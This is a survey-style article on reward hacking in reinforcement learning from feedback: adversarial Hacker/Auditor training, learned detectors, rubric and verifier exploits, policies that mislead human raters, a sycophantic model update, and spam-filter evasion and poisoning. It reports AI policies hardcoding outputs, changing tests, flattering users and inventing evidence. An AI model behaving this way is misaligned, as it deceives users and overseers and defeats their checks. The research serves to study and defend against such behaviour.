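Here h stands for a response's activations and r for its reward. G measures how much the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, and C measures whether the Hacker's response differs from the rejected response in the same direction as the preferred one does. A high S marks a response as a likely exploit.

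As an example, suppose the reward model has only two activations and its last layer adds them together, plus 1.

| Response | Activations | Reward | C | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | (0, 0) | 1 | | | |
| Preferred | (1, 0) | 2 | | | |
| Hacker, first response | (3, 1) | 5 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Hacker, second response | (1, 3) | 5 | 0.32 | 3 | 2.05 |

Both of the Hacker's responses get a reward of 5. The first goes further in the direction that separated the preferred response from the rejected one. The second gets most of its reward from the other activation, which did not contribute to that preference. Its S is therefore much higher, and it becomes a training example of exploitation.

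This guess can be wrong in both directions. If the preferred response was more accurate and the Hacker's response is better organised, a real improvement could get a high S. If the preferred response was longer and the Hacker's is padded to an absurd length, C may be close to 1 and S close to 0. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss exploits like this padding.

The direction matters less than the reward when selecting examples. The Auditor separated genuine responses from exploits with an AUROC of 0.82 when examples were selected by S, 0.78 when they were selected by G alone, and 0.70 when they were selected by direction alone. Most of the Auditor's ability therefore comes from training on Hacker responses that outscore the preferred answer.

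The Hacker trains by reinforcement learning on

Hacker's reward = r + 0.5 log A − 0.1 × KL divergence

where A is the Auditor's estimate that the response is honest. When A falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the middle term falls from −0.05 to −2.3, so the Hacker gains most from responses that score highly and also escape detection. Beigi and colleagues also tried multiplying r by a power of A. This drew the Hacker towards good, honest responses, which score highly on both, and the share of its outputs that were verified exploits fell from 71% to 44%.

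### Keeping the two in balance

If the Auditor learns too quickly, it rejects everything the Hacker writes, which gives the Hacker no hint about what to change, but if it learns too slowly, it misses new exploits. During a 200-step warm-up, the Auditor therefore updates once for every five Hacker updates. After that, it updates only while its average score A for the Hacker's recent responses is above 0.5, meaning the Hacker is currently fooling it. When Beigi and colleagues skipped the warm-up, the final policy's rate of cheating on programming tasks rose from 18.4% to 25.5%.

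A second problem is that the Auditor may forget old tricks. The Hacker may abandon a trick once the Auditor detects it, and after enough updates without examples of that trick, the Auditor may no longer recognise it. Storing up to 1,000 old responses prevents this. The store keeps responses with a high S that the Auditor still rates as honest and discards those it now detects easily. With room for only 250 responses, cheating rose to 25.0%, while doubling the store to 2,000 barely changed the result.

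The third stabiliser stops the two models from chasing each other's latest change. The Hacker trains against a slow-moving copy of the Auditor, whose weights follow this rule:

new copy = 0.995 × old copy + 0.005 × current Auditor

After about 138 updates, the original weights make up less than half of the copy. A copy that moved twice as fast led to a cheating rate of 21.5%.

### Training a policy with the Auditor's help

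In the second stage, the Auditor stops learning and the Hacker is no longer needed. A fresh policy trains on the gated reward, which is the reward model's score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimate:

gated reward = r × A^γ

The exponent γ is 2 for most tasks and 3 for code. In a test on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, a difference that barely separates the two groups. The Auditor's scores (A) averaged 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, a response keeps 79% of its reward if A is 0.89 and 4% if A is 0.21.

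Multiplication works only if the rewards are positive. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no fixed zero, so its scores can be negative. Multiplying a score of −4 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.16, which rewards the exploit. A developer would first have to rescale the scores, as Beigi and colleagues probably did, since the scores they report lie between 0 and 1.

The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Gaming is the share of programming answers in which the model cheats, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs or changing the tests. Sycophancy is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it.

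| Training | Gaming | Hidden tests passed | Sycophancy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| Reward model ensemble | 40.6% | 36.5% | 49.8% | 66.9 |
| Adv-RM | 36.4% | 37.3% | 47.6% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's data | 32.3% | 36.8% | 43.1% | 70.4 |
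| Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% | 36.4% | 78.6 |

With the Auditor, the policy kept nearly all the helpfulness gained in plain training, and sycophancy rose by only about two points. Gaming was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, so they may have tuned their own method more carefully than the others. Adv-RM is also at a disadvantage in this comparison because its two reward models probably both reward flattery.

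The retrained reward model is the most informative comparison, since it used the same Hacker data. The gate can remove almost all of a response's reward, whereas retraining on some extra pairs changes the scores less. This is a more likely explanation for the retrained model's weaker result than the one Beigi and colleagues give, which is that retraining is a one-time fix while the Auditor checks continuously. The Auditor is also fixed by then, and both models score every new response. Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether an Auditor beats several rounds of retraining.

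The Auditor might also be relying partly on a shortcut, recognising who wrote a response, because all its honest examples come from the dataset and all its exploits come from the Hacker. Kirchner and colleagues suspected the same weakness when their two provers developed different styles. The Auditor can't be relying on this shortcut alone, because the policy would not have become more helpful if the Auditor had rejected everything a model wrote.

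Beigi and colleagues also tested whether exploits and defences carry over between tasks. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one only on sycophancy raised its code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The starting rates match the paper's results for the older Llama-2-7B rather than Llama-3.1-8B.

Auditors transferred well between similar flaws. One trained on excessive length reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, close to the 38.4% achieved by one trained on sycophancy. Transfer to or from code was much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.55–0.62, not far above chance. The sycophancy Auditor still lowered gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, but an ordinary KL penalty achieved 47.9% on Llama-2-7B. The gate may have acted like a stronger KL penalty, because it shrinks the rewards while the penalty stays the same size. A developer can't count on one Auditor to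 catch a kind of exploit that its Hacker never tried.

### Detectors that keep learning

Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can safely stop learning because the Hacker has already attacked it harder than an ordinary policy would. But the policy in the second stage is rewarded for raising A as well as r, so with enough training it could find responses that the Hacker missed. Developers could instead keep updating the detector while the policy trains, or write new penalties during training, as Baldo and colleagues do.

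*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to distinguish the policy's outputs from a set of demonstrations. The policy's reward is the detector's estimate of the probability that an output is a demonstration, provided the output passes an automatic check. In one task, the policy solves arithmetic puzzles and returns both its program and the file that tests it, so it can pass the check by changing the tests.

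An ideal detector would estimate this probability as

D = share among demonstrations / (share among demonstrations + share among policy outputs)

In this task, 10% of the demonstrations cheated. Suppose 60% of the policy's solutions also cheat, and the detector's output, D, depends only on whether a solution cheats. Then D is 0.1/0.7, or 0.14, for a cheating solution and 0.9/1.3, or 0.69, for an honest one. A cheating solution therefore earns about a fifth as much reward as an honest one that passes, and it earns even less as cheating becomes more common.

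The training runs fit this account. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell to 1% by the end, compared with more than 96% for policies trained without the detector, whatever the strength of their KL penalty. The share of puzzles actually solved rose from about 20% to 60%. However, because the detector learns from demonstrations, it penalises anything unlike them, including better solutions.

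Continued learning also makes training less stable. When Damani and colleagues gave the detector whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely as the policy adapted. Giving the detector short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier. Careful engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

A fixed scorer can still be good enough for a particular training run. *AdvJudge-Zero* fine-tuned an LLM judge on a varied set of known failures, and with that judge none of the ten runs on each of two mathematics datasets collapsed. With the original judge, five runs collapsed on one dataset and three on the other.

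### When both sides settle on empty answers

In all of these games, one side gains when the other makes a mistake. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to compare them. At each step, the model writes several solutions to a programming problem and then scores them in pairs. The problem's tests show which solutions are correct, and the model earns reward both for writing correct solutions and for scoring pairs accurately.

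This arrangement can collapse because bad programs are easy to judge. Suppose that when the model tries to solve the problems, its programs pass the tests 5% of the time and it earns an average of 0.70 for judging them. With equal weights, its total reward is 0.75. If it instead submits empty programs and correctly rejects them all, it earns nothing for writing but 1.00 for judging, so its total is higher. Singh and colleagues warn that training can settle into this pattern, with the generator producing empty or trivially wrong answers for the verifier to reject. To prevent it, they train the verifier only on pairs in which at least one solution is correct, so a batch of empty programs earns nothing.

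The verifier can also collapse by itself. It scores each solution between 0 and 1 and gets more reward the closer the score is to the truth, so it can guarantee half the maximum reward by scoring everything 0.5 without checking anything. Singh and colleagues therefore reward the verifier only for scores within 0.2 of the truth, which means a score of 0.5 earns nothing.

Both rules depend on tests that the model can't influence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that training often fails to produce a reliable scorer when a model generates all its own reward signals, and concludes that developers still need external human preference data.

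With these rules in place, the combined training improved the model's programs as well as its judgements. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, its first attempts were correct 8.7 percentage points more often than a model trained only to write programs. Singh and colleagues also trained a version that learned to judge from solutions the model had written before training began. When both versions chose among their own solutions, the one that had learned from solutions written during training did better on all three programming benchmarks.

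## How the loop is over-optimised and gamed

If retraining a reward model on its known errors works, a policy should be able to train on the new model for longer before the quality of its replies falls. Baldo and colleagues tested this with the counselling reward model described earlier, which had led a policy to open most of its replies with "Okay". A policy trained on the retrained reward model also hacked it.

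### A retrained reward model, hacked again

During an earlier training run, a language model had listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to overrate, such as asking several questions at once. Baldo and colleagues used this list to build about 15,000 new preference pairs. The preferred reply in each pair showed none of the habits and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt and showed at least one habit. Baldo and colleagues then trained a new reward model on these pairs and about 30,000 existing ones.

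The new reward model was barely more accurate on test pairs than the original (78.61%, up from 78.48%). When a policy was trained on the new model, its reward kept rising, but its score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of counselling conversations, rose and then fell, as it had with the original model.

Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones, but their two lists overlap a good deal. Both include stacked questions, menus of options, restating the client's words before asking anything, and long explanations of clinical reasons. The new list adds one-word replies such as "Night.", generic sign-offs, and questions about how an exercise felt before the client has tried it. The one-word replies may be a side effect of the retraining, because many habits in the new pairs made replies longer and the model could have learned to favour short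 ones. The lists are only a rough guide, though, because a language model wrote them, and its prompt named length, stacked questions and formulaic openers as typical problems.

The reward model may also have learned less from the new pairs than their number suggests. Baldo and colleagues required that the preferred reply score well under the old model, but not that the old model rank the pair wrongly. It probably ranked most of them correctly already, and a reward model learns little from such easy pairs. Adv-RM, by contrast, keeps only pairs that the target model ranks wrongly. Baldo and colleagues also retrained just once, in one domain, so the failure of this one plausible patch doesn't show that every patch must fail.

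### Why a failed attack doesn't rule this out

Adv-RM's attack failed after two rounds of retraining, which is compatible with the counselling result because the two tests can find different errors. Bukharin and colleagues reran an adversary that succeeds only when two reward models disagree. Baldo and colleagues trained an ordinary policy, which is rewarded for any high-scoring output, including outputs that exploit errors shared by every available reward model.

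The exploits also differ in severity. Adv-RM searches for individual responses that are terrible. A counselling reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless by itself, so Adv-RM would never flag it. The opening becomes a fault when most replies use it, and a search that evaluates one response at a time can't detect that.

An ordinary training run is also a large search. The counselling policy trained for 200 steps with 512 replies per step, so the reward model scored about 102,000 replies, and training reinforced any that it overrated.

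Policies trained up to three times as long on Adv-RM's hardened reward model before exploiting it, but this delay doesn't show that the exploits were gone. A reward model can resist its original adversary and last longer in training but still fail eventually.

Baldo and colleagues also gave the reward model the policy's earlier replies in the same conversation, since it might then score repeated openings lower. They let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated client and averaged the scores. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and some of the same habits returned.

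### Penalties written during training

Their own remedy, called Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses along with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that scored above their group's average, and it can add one new penalty to a list. The habit has to appear in responses to at least two prompts, and a further check discards penalties that repeat an existing one. A smaller model then checks every response against the whole list:

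reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that y triggers)

Suppose the reward model scores a plain reply 1.0 and a reply with two of the listed habits 1.6. The penalties reduce the second score to 0.6, so training now favours the plain reply. The system drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

The timing matters because the training algorithm compares each response only with others to the same prompt. If all sixteen responses in a group share a habit, the penalty lowers each score by 0.5 and their relative scores don't change. When 30% of responses have the habit, nearly every group contains some responses with it and some without. At 99%, about 85% of groups would contain only responses with the habit, and the penalty would have no effect in those groups.

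| Training | Counselling, peak | Counselling, final | Stories, peak | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties improved both policies on the outside benchmarks, although the reward model scored their responses lower. Quality still fell after its peak, by 0.12 points in counselling (0.32 without the penalties) and by 1.6 in stories (4.1 without them). The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured the method. However, two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and found final gaps at least as large.

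About half of the counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural rather than templated. Clinical accuracy rose by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale. The penalties therefore worked mainly by suppressing formulaic writing. They also helped when Baldo and colleagues combined them with the retrained reward model, so a developer can use both methods.

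Without penalties, repetition spread to text the reward model never scored. The share of the story policy's reasoning traces that mentioned the online forum its prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

Dynalize can penalise a habit only after the policy has started to show it, and only if a language model identifies it as bad. The smaller model's judgements also become part of the reward, so a policy could learn to evade them in a longer run. *IR³* (2026) proposes a related correction that estimates how much of a reward comes from hacking and subtracts it. One version automatically raises the penalty when hacking exceeds a set ceiling and lowers it afterwards.

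### Which errors a policy exploits

A policy exploits only some of the mistakes a scorer makes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) examines which ones matter, using a task where a program can compute the true quality of every response. In the task, access rules allow or block requests to a computer system. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A 4-billion-parameter model explains a decision by citing features as the reasons for it, and a program works out which features actually determined the decision.

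The true reward combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of deciding features that the explanation cites:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose three features decide a case. The table compares the true reward with a flawed scorer that measures only recall.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | True reward | Recall-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites exactly the three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
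| Cites three, two of them right | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cites eight, including the three | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

A model that is uncertain which features matter gets a higher score from the recall-only scorer by citing nearly all of them, but this padding earns less true reward than an honest guess.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each scorer's selection error, the probability that it gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, counting ties as half. They also measured whether its scores were, on average, above the true reward (optimistic) or below it (pessimistic). They then trained the model for 150 steps with each scorer, starting from a true reward of 0.731. Two figures in the last column come from two runs.

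| What the training scorer does | Selection error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Measures the true reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the case | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

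The policies padded their explanations under the sufficiency and recall-only scorers, which are both optimistic. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The scorer that checked only the decision soon gave every response full marks. With no difference in scores to learn from, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Confusing related features did little harm because it rarely changed which explanation ranked higher.

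Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that an optimistic scorer does 2.3 times as much damage as a pessimistic one for the same selection error, after adjusting for training steps in which the model learned nothing. Without that adjustment, a noisy scorer that misread 15% of features did about as much damage as the recall-only one. The scorers differed more clearly in the scores they gave at the end of training. The noisy scorer gave scores of about 0.35 to 0.5, which would prompt a developer to investigate, while the optimistic scorers gave nearly perfect scores, which hid the damage.

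The team repeated the experiment with different software, a second base model and other settings. The sufficiency scorer again reduced true quality in all ten runs, clearly in seven. The loss was smaller, between 0.02 and 0.10 compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations the team tested accounted for the difference. No model in the study was larger than 4 billion parameters. A run scored by an LLM judge ended at 0.865, level with the true reward, so an imperfect judge doesn't always lead to hacking.

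These results suggest that the loop should search first for bad responses that the scorer overrates, and then for good ones that it underrates, because training can move the policy towards overrated responses. Measuring a scorer in advance is harder outside this kind of task, because the developer needs to know the true ranking and think of the right test cases. Arunkumar and colleagues detected the weakness to padding because their test set included padded explanations.

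Padding appears in less artificial settings too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a judge to write critiques that match those of human reviewers. When the reward measured recall, the judge wrote far too many critiques and did worse on benchmarks. The researchers switched to a measure that includes precision, but after longer training the judge began repeating identical critiques, so they had to tell the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

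### Rubrics that reward adding more

A rubric replaces one overall score with a list of criteria for each prompt, such as "mentions that the patient should avoid alcohol". A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that policies can exploit both the judge's mistakes and the gaps in the rubric, even though writing down what a good answer should contain seems to make the reward harder to game.

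In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three leading models from different companies scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in each field.

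Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so late in training most of the credit the policy gained was undeserved. With the strong judge, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend.

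The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the right one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong judge, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that a better judge reduces the number of exploits but does not eliminate any type.

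Even a perfect judge would not close the gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

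The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Such a rubric works much like the recall-only scorer, since an extra claim may earn credit and rarely loses any for being wrong or irrelevant. As expected, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational, and they had no human comparison of the two policies.

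Their results suggest adding criteria that penalise errors and padding, but listing the facts an answer needs is far easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Other proposals change how training uses the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes random criteria at every step, so the rubric varies from step to step. This may make particular criteria harder to exploit, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubrics before training starts.

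It is hard to detect when hacking starts if a judge has several unknown biases at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant known biases in a judge so that they can see when a policy begins to exploit each one and test whether a monitoring agent detects the exploitation.

### Policies that win over the raters

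Every round of the loop needs new labels, and people can overrate a response just as a reward model can. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes people more likely to do so. The policies answered questions about long stories or wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

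Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the policies' outputs after training, although the outputs were barely more correct. In one of the story settings, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Evaluators' feedback indicated that the policies had learned to invent supporting evidence and write harder-to-read programs.

Later work casts serious doubt on how much of this comes from ordinary training. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports major problems in the code for the story task. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. The policy usually saw only a short opening extract, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore learn little besides how to persuade.

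The post's researchers supplied the full stories and used a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything. But the original paper didn't mention this choice and presented its set-up as standard practice. The original experiment is therefore best read as evidence about what happens when the scorer can't check the facts.

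Most raters in a loop can be fooled, because they often have little time and the loop's search favours responses that look better than they are. Adding votes doesn't help when this happens. If raters make mistakes independently, a majority of three accepts 37% of wrong answers when each rater accepts 41%, but 72% when each accepts 65%.

Clearer evidence comes from ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal,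 which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

The tests before release missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their ratings, preferences and usage were compared with those for the old version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the user data looked good. It later committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when such comparisons are favourable.

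These users rated honestly, but a loop that retrains on open feedback also lets outsiders plant false ratings, as spammers have done by sending false reports to mail filters.

### Whether hardening can converge

Researchers disagree about how far repeated hardening can go. Results from Bukharin and colleagues support the view that it can converge. Beigi and colleagues describe their Auditor, which examines a reward model's internal activations, as an effective way to control hacking. The transfer they found between some tasks would make hacking more manageable than an endless supply of unrelated tricks. Neither team claims that its scorer would withstand unlimited training.

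Baldo and colleagues disagree, arguing that even after developers correct specific biases, "the policy is likely to find other ways to exploit" the reward model. They consider it hard, perhaps impossible, to avoid every exploit with reward models alone, so they think training needs something that responds to new exploits as they appear. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly found that a more accurate judge didn't make up for what the rubric left out.

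The two sides partly mean different things by convergence. The proof by Skalse and colleagues practically rules out convergence to a reward model with no exploits. A weaker form, in which a policy can't reach the remaining exploits within a planned amount of training, is possible, and Adv-RM's results are encouraging. But a longer run or a more capable policy searches further, so a reward model that was good enough for one generation of policies may not be good enough for the next.

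Training a fresh policy after every round would show how far hardening can go. If each round lengthened the time before outside quality falls by a similar factor, a developer could harden a scorer for any planned run. If that time levelled off, as the gains did after three rounds in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, more rounds would waste labels. Baldo and colleagues ran only one round of retraining and Bukharin and colleagues only two, too few to tell which is the case.

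Until then, it is safer to limit training and use something other than the score to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become without the rubric in the prompt. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

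With the strong judge, the gap was still shrinking at the end of training, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model. This signal measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric omits. Finding those omissions requires a check that uses a different source, such as experts comparing whole answers, and developers have to keep its results out of the reward.

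## What happened when spam filters were retrained against spammers

Most experiments on hardening reward models have run for one to four rounds. Email providers have been running much the same loop for more than twenty years, retraining their filters as spammers find new ways past them.

### How a filter adds up words

The classic statistical spam filter, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight based on how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. It then adds up the weights:

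score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

If half of all mail is spam, the first term is zero. A word 7.4 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail has a weight of +2, and one 2.7 times as common in legitimate mail has a weight of −1.

Suppose the filter blocks every message that scores 3 or more. A message with three spam-like words at +2 each scores 6, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds four innocent words at −1 each, such as "agenda" and "thesis", the total falls to 2 and the message gets through.

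Retraining can counter this trick. Once the four words are as common in spam as in legitimate mail, their weights rise to 0 and the spam message scores 6 again. But legitimate mail also loses the benefit of those words. A real email with two spam-like words and the same four innocent ones used to score 0, but now it scores 4 and the filter blocks it.

Many of the labels for retraining come from users. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes how Google's filters learned from clicks on Gmail's "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Users mark only the filter's mistakes, and many never mark anything. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, a careless training process could count most copies of it as legitimate mail. Legitimate mail wrongly marked as spam is even harder to find, because many users rarely open their spam folder.

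### The game between filter and spammer

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game. In their main experiment, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each added word, so adding up to 20 words can be worthwhile. The filter gains one point for each correct decision, loses one for letting spam through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message.

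The spammer moves first and finds the cheapest change that gets each message past an ordinary naive Bayes filter. The filter then takes this strategy into account when it estimates how likely a message x′ is to be spam:

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = Σ P(x | spam)

The sum covers every original message x that the spammer would send as x′, including x′ itself if the spammer would leave it unchanged. In the earlier example, the disguised message scores only 2. But the filter would have blocked it without the four innocent words, and four is the fewest that get it through. A rational spammer would therefore send this message, so the filter adds the probability of the original spam to its estimate.

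Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results with the 10-point penalty:

| Spammer | Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Ordinary | 94 | 2 |
| Adds words | Ordinary | 481 | 2 |
| Adds words | Anticipates the changes | 93 | 0 |
| Swaps in synonyms | Ordinary | 408 | 2 |
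| Swaps in synonyms | Anticipates the changes | 164 | 1 |

The near-complete recovery depends on strong assumptions. The spammer and the filter's designer know each other's costs, and the spammer also knows every weight in the filter but doesn't realise that the filter will respond. The filter is built for a spammer who always finds the lowest-cost disguise. The original training mail is free of tampering, and changing a word in two steps never costs less than changing it directly.

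When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other, the filter's results kept alternating between two levels. Spammers added the words the filter rated most innocent, retraining made those words suspicious, and spammers switched to others. Few spam messages in the next round contained the old words, so retraining made them innocent again. Each new model was trained only on the latest round of mail, which made this reversal much more likely.

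### How far retraining restored the filter

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), called these assumptions unrealistic and tested spammers who didn't know the filter's weights. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but maximum entropy chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. With both set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. They attribute part of the 10% to users' labelling mistakes and disagreements.

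A spammer can guess which words are innocent by comparing public text, such as news articles, with a collection of spam. Sending test messages is more effective. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, then changes the delivered one a word at a time until the filter blocks it, which leaves it just over the threshold. The spammer then adds dictionary words to this message one at a time, and any word that gets it delivered is innocent.

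The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| How the spammer finds words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Compares public text with spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Takes the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searches for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The more accurate filter was easier to beat than naive Bayes once spammers could test it, because it relied heavily on a few words with large weights. Limiting the size of the weights forced spammers to add 60–100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable. Accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to robustness, just as benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to the robustness of reward models.

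Lowd and Meek then disguised the spam in 5,000 recent messages, added these messages to the training data with extra weight, and retrained the filters. Before retraining, the attacks that used test messages had made naive Bayes block 63–87% less spam and the other filter more than 99% less. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much disguised spam as they had blocked undisguised spam before the attack. They also did slightly better than before on undisguised spam.

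The spammer had no chance to respond to the retrained filters, so the test doesn't show whether this apparently complete recovery would last. The disguises in training and testing used words from the same list of 1,000, a weakness shared by any test that reuses old hard cases. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. They found no other defence that worked.

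### Mail designed to be learned as spam

Retraining also gives attackers a way to change the filter. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, that uses messages full of ordinary words. These messages are spam, so users or the filter's operator label them correctly. The filter then learns to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. Victims who keep losing real messages may turn the filter off, which lets all the spam through.

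SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Apart from a correction for rare words, the formula is

word score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam containing the word and h the share of legitimate mail containing it. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 messages of each kind, and a rare word appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the word, s becomes 1.98% and h stays at 0.2%, so the score jumps to 0.91. A common word that appears in 500 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages rises only from 0.04 to 0.19. The attack therefore does most damage to rare words, such as technical terms, that used to identify real mail.

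When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. Each attack message contained 90,000 words taken from online discussion groups. The 1% figure understates the attack's size, because 204 such messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the 10,000 original messages combined. An operator who checked message length would notice the attack messages.

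A smaller attack can block one particular email. A company bidding for a contract could send the client spam that mentions a rival's name, products and staff, so that the client's filter blocks the rival's bid. Nelson and colleagues changed the filter's classification of 60% of 20 target emails using 300 attack messages and correctly guessing only 30% of the target's words.

One of the two defences tested trains a small filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse on a set of mail with known labels. In a small test, this caught every dictionary-style attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted attack because the damage affects a future email that isn't in the set.

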